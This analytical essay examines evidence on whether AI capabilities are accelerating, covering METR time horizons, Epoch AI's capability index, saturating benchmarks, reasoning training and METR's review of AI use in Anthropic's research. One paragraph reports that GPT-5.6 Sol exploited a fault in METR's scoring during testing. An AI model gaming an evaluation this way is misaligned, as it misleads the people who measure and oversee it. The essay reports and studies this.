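| Since 2019 | 196 | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 | 17-fold |

The shorter doubling times are good evidence that growth is faster than it was before 2023. They don't show that growth is still accelerating, because the three periods overlap and a single speed-up around 2024 would produce the same series of doubling times.

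Part of the change comes from the new set of tasks. With the previous set of 170 tasks, the doubling times were 165 days since 2023 and 109 days since 2024. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. A correction to the statistical model in March 2026 had a smaller effect, lowering the estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress at the fastest rate in the table.

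Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. A program scores every task, no other people or agents are involved, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. These are strong reasons not to read a horizon as the length of job a model can take over, but weaker reasons to doubt the growth rate. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would be doubled too, and the doubling time would stay the same. It would change only if the error were proportionally larger for long tasks than for short ones. That is possible, because METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

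### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually completes and tasks that it usually fails. By early 2026, it was running out of tasks that models usually failed. It estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 12 hours, twice the value for a model released two months earlier, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of those months was real or a statistical artefact. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

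Cheating makes the problem worse. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in mid-2026, its estimate was 11.3 hours if attempts that exploited a fault in the scoring counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every 89 days. How cheating is scored could therefore make the latest model look well behind the trend or far ahead of it.

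METR's next set of tasks included much longer ones. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that models are improving fast and that their progress is getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the main figures: recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, longer than the 89 days in the January table but shorter than the 131. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the doubling time is still shrinking.

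The update also included tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. So the fast doubling time applies to work that a program can check, and no comparable series exists for other work.

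### Epoch AI's capability index

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The scale has no maximum, but it still depends on benchmarks hard enough to separate the best models.

Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, a speedup of about 90%. It warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by about 40%, but the change came in October 2024.

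The estimated speed-up in April 2024 came five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, but reasoning models could still explain it, because the fitting method can account for much of that gap. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to the record-setting reasoning models, which gained 14 points a year, and to the record-setting ordinary models, which gained 6. When o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other. A fit with a single bend requires the two lines to meet, which these would do in early February 2024. A jump in September followed by a steeper climb can therefore look like a bend several months earlier.

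The jump also shows in individual scores. GPT-4o scored 128.8 points in May 2024, and o1-preview scored 135.8 in September. The record then rose steadily from 136.6 (o1-mini, September 2024) to 150.0 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 162.5 (Claude Fable 5, June 2026), about 15 points a year in both periods. No model beat Fable 5 until September, when the record was almost 3 points below the trend line. GPT-6 Astra then scored 167, which put the record back above the line.

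In an earlier and more formal test, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added one observation and repeated the test. On the capability index, METR's horizons and a combined mathematics index, two separate lines predicted best, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models.

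This supports a jump followed by a lasting faster rate. But on individual measures, several of the curves that keep getting steeper predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not rule out a rate that keeps rising. On the fourth measure, an index based on the machine learning test WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a modest change.

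### What single benchmarks can show

Progress looks more dramatic on individual tests. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of its mathematics collection, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. By then, Epoch AI had corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and had reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems, so the two scores are not from the same test. Part of the rise may come from the corrections, because a correct solution is marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong.

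ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025, followed a similar course. Reasoning models scored in single digits at first, and Google reported 77% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. In March 2026, the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, an interactive test on which the best models initially scored below 1%.

Test designers choose problems that current models fail, because a test that models already pass is useless. As a result, scores rise steeply even if the underlying progress is steady. Suppose a model's odds of solving a problem grow tenfold every six months. Starting from 3%, its score would be 24% after six months, 76% after a year and 97% after a year and a half. Progress would seem to speed up and then stall, even though the odds grew at a constant rate. Once models have nearly solved a test, its designers replace it with a new one, and the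 same curve can begin again.

Benchmark designers also can't avoid favouring problems with definite answers. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, who work on the International AI Safety Report, list several gains on such problems. They report that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% within the year. They stress that the results are striking where answers are easy to verify.

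### How much of the speed-up comes from reasoning training

The best evidence comes from pairs of models that differ mainly in whether they reason at length. Epoch AI's index contains several:

| Ordinary version | Reasoning version | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 (128.8) | o1-preview (135.8) | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (133.1) | DeepSeek-R1 (139.7) | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, July 2025 (139.0) | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 (144.8) | 5.7 |
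| Kimi K2 (140.6) | Kimi K2 Thinking (146.1) | 5.5 |

R1 is the most informative case. Its reasoning stages used about 5.5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining and added more than 6 points, which is over a year's progress at the old pace. The ordinary versions of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 had probably already had some reinforcement learning, so the last two rows may understate the effect. All four rows include the benefit of longer chains of thought, which Ord credits with most of the early gain.

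Converting a model in this way adds about 6 points, but the record rose by almost 26 points between o1-mini and Fable 5. The conversion can explain the initial jump but not the faster rate afterwards, which must come from things that developers could keep improving. Developers changed several of these at once. Epoch AI notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and visible reasoning all arrived within a few months of each other.

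Larger base models contributed less than they once had, at least at first. GPT-4.5, with ten times the pretraining compute of its predecessor, reached 137.6 points in February 2025, about 8 more than the last version of GPT-4o. By then, o1 had already reached 142.7 with much less training. Bengio and colleagues likewise say the gains of 2025 came largely without bigger training runs. Outsiders have little evidence for 2026. In *AI #197*, an issue of a weekly AI newsletter, thezvi reports that OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time. Such a series could help separate the effects of better pretraining from those of better reinforcement learning.

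Ordinary models also sped up, so reasoning training may not explain all of the faster progress. The best ordinary models gained only 1.4 points in the 13 months before April 2024, then 10 points in the next 11 months. Epoch AI's line of 6 points a year averages over the two periods. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the slow start may be partly measurement error. Still, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was setting records before any reasoning model was on the market. Some later ordinary models also learned from reasoning models. Epoch AI points out that DeepSeek-V3 was partly distilled from an early version of R1, which also makes the second row of the table harder to interpret.

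More inference compute can account for some of the rise since 2025. Of the 13 record-setting models released with or after o1-mini, five were "pro" versions, for which OpenAI spends more computation on each answer. The three most recent pro versions scored 2 to 3 points above the standard versions, equal to about two to two and a half months of progress. Without the pro versions, OpenAI's main line rose from 150.0 points in August 2025 to 161.1 in July 2026, or 12 points a year. That is still twice the old pace, although the standard versions may also use more computation per answer than they used to.

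The software that connects a model to its tools also affects its horizon. METR ran the same tasks with two such programs, and o3's horizon was 94 minutes with the first and 78 with the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 and 164. Both differences are less than half a doubling, so a change of program alone can't explain a hundredfold increase. Neither comparison measures how much a model gains from having tools at all.

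WeirdML is the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. It allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers haven't made a focus of reinforcement learning, so the acceleration on other measures may depend partly on tools and targeted training. In its 2025 comparison of reasoning models with ordinary ones, Epoch AI found essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks and gains of more than 5 points on most of the others. The tests that hardly benefited included guessing where a photograph was taken and writing fiction. But reasoning models did better on some visual tests and on a test of open-ended answers, so it is hard to predict which skills will improve.

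This evidence suggests that reasoning training caused the jump, and that more reinforcement learning, longer thinking and targeted practice together caused the faster rate. How much each contributed is unknown. The acceleration is mostly in mathematics, programming and similar work, since three of Epoch AI's four measures concentrate on those subjects.

### Anthropic's reported doubling

The strongest claim that progress is still speeding up comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR had access to internal data and staff for 11 weeks and used Anthropic's own version of the capability index, which also covers unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic's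 models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI use in research, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but called that estimate very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR was told that models mostly assist researchers rather than work alone. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said AI made them up to 12 times as fast.

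Outsiders can't check most of this. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a reply reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details would show competitors how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but found it hard to say by how much.

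Public scores confirm that Anthropic sped up, but they suggest that part of the speedup came from catching up with other companies. On Epoch AI's index, the score of Anthropic's best released model rose by 13 points a year between February 2024 and September 2025, then by 22 points a year until June 2026, or 1.7 times as fast. The record across all companies kept rising by about 15 points a year. Anthropic started the second period 3 points behind the leader and finished it in front, and a company that is catching up can copy what has already worked elsewhere. METR also cautioned that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the speedup in late 2025.

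### Progress on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, updated in November 2026, reports the estimated success rate of the company's AI agents on its own researchers' work. On tasks that take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The rate also varied by kind of work and was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

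The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these figures and similar ones from Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what models can do. He estimates that the horizon at 80% reliability is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates derived from benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam allowed for unclear or impossible requests in OpenAI's data, so these can't explain the whole gap. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or the best-known forecasts implied.

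OpenAI's figures show faster growth at lower reliability. The odds of success on two- to four-hour tasks rose by a factor of 2.9 in seven months. Doubling the length of a task cut the odds by a factor of about 2 in March and 1.6 in October. The improvement was therefore equivalent to 1.5 to 2.3 doublings in the length of task that models could complete at the same odds, or one doubling every three to five months. That is close to METR's pace, although researchers may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved. Naam's case is convincing about the level of ability, but the evidence on the rate of growth is mixed. The length of tasks that models sometimes complete seems to be growing faster than the length they complete reliably, and Claude Opus 4.5 showed the same pattern on METR's tests.

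An experiment from mid-2026 also weakens the claim that AI is already driving AI research. METR had six models try to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already optimised in 78 recorded steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the two best models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made improvements of about 1% and 1.5% on budgets of up to $10,000. METR roughly estimates that people spend around $2,500 for each 1%. Newer models may do better, but these were among the strongest available a few months before METR reported Anthropic's doubled pace.

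Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the recent acceleration. If they are right, the pace of progress depends on budgets that can't grow at this rate for long. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast of a slowdown used similar reasoning about compute, and Ord expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027.

### Where the trends lead

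METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop Anthropic's progress within 12 months, but it had changed its mind about this several times and was not confident. If the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, then by late 2027 models will succeed half the time at checkable tasks that take people about ten working weeks. In the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast from 2025, by the end of 2026 models already complete tasks that take people several months.

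Epoch AI's trend line puts the record score on the capability index at 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. If the rate stays the same, the record will be near 184 a year later. If the whole field doubles its pace, as METR believes Anthropic has, it will be near 198. The 14-point difference is several times the uncertainty in any one score, so another year of results should show whether the rate is rising, if some benchmarks are still hard enough to measure it.
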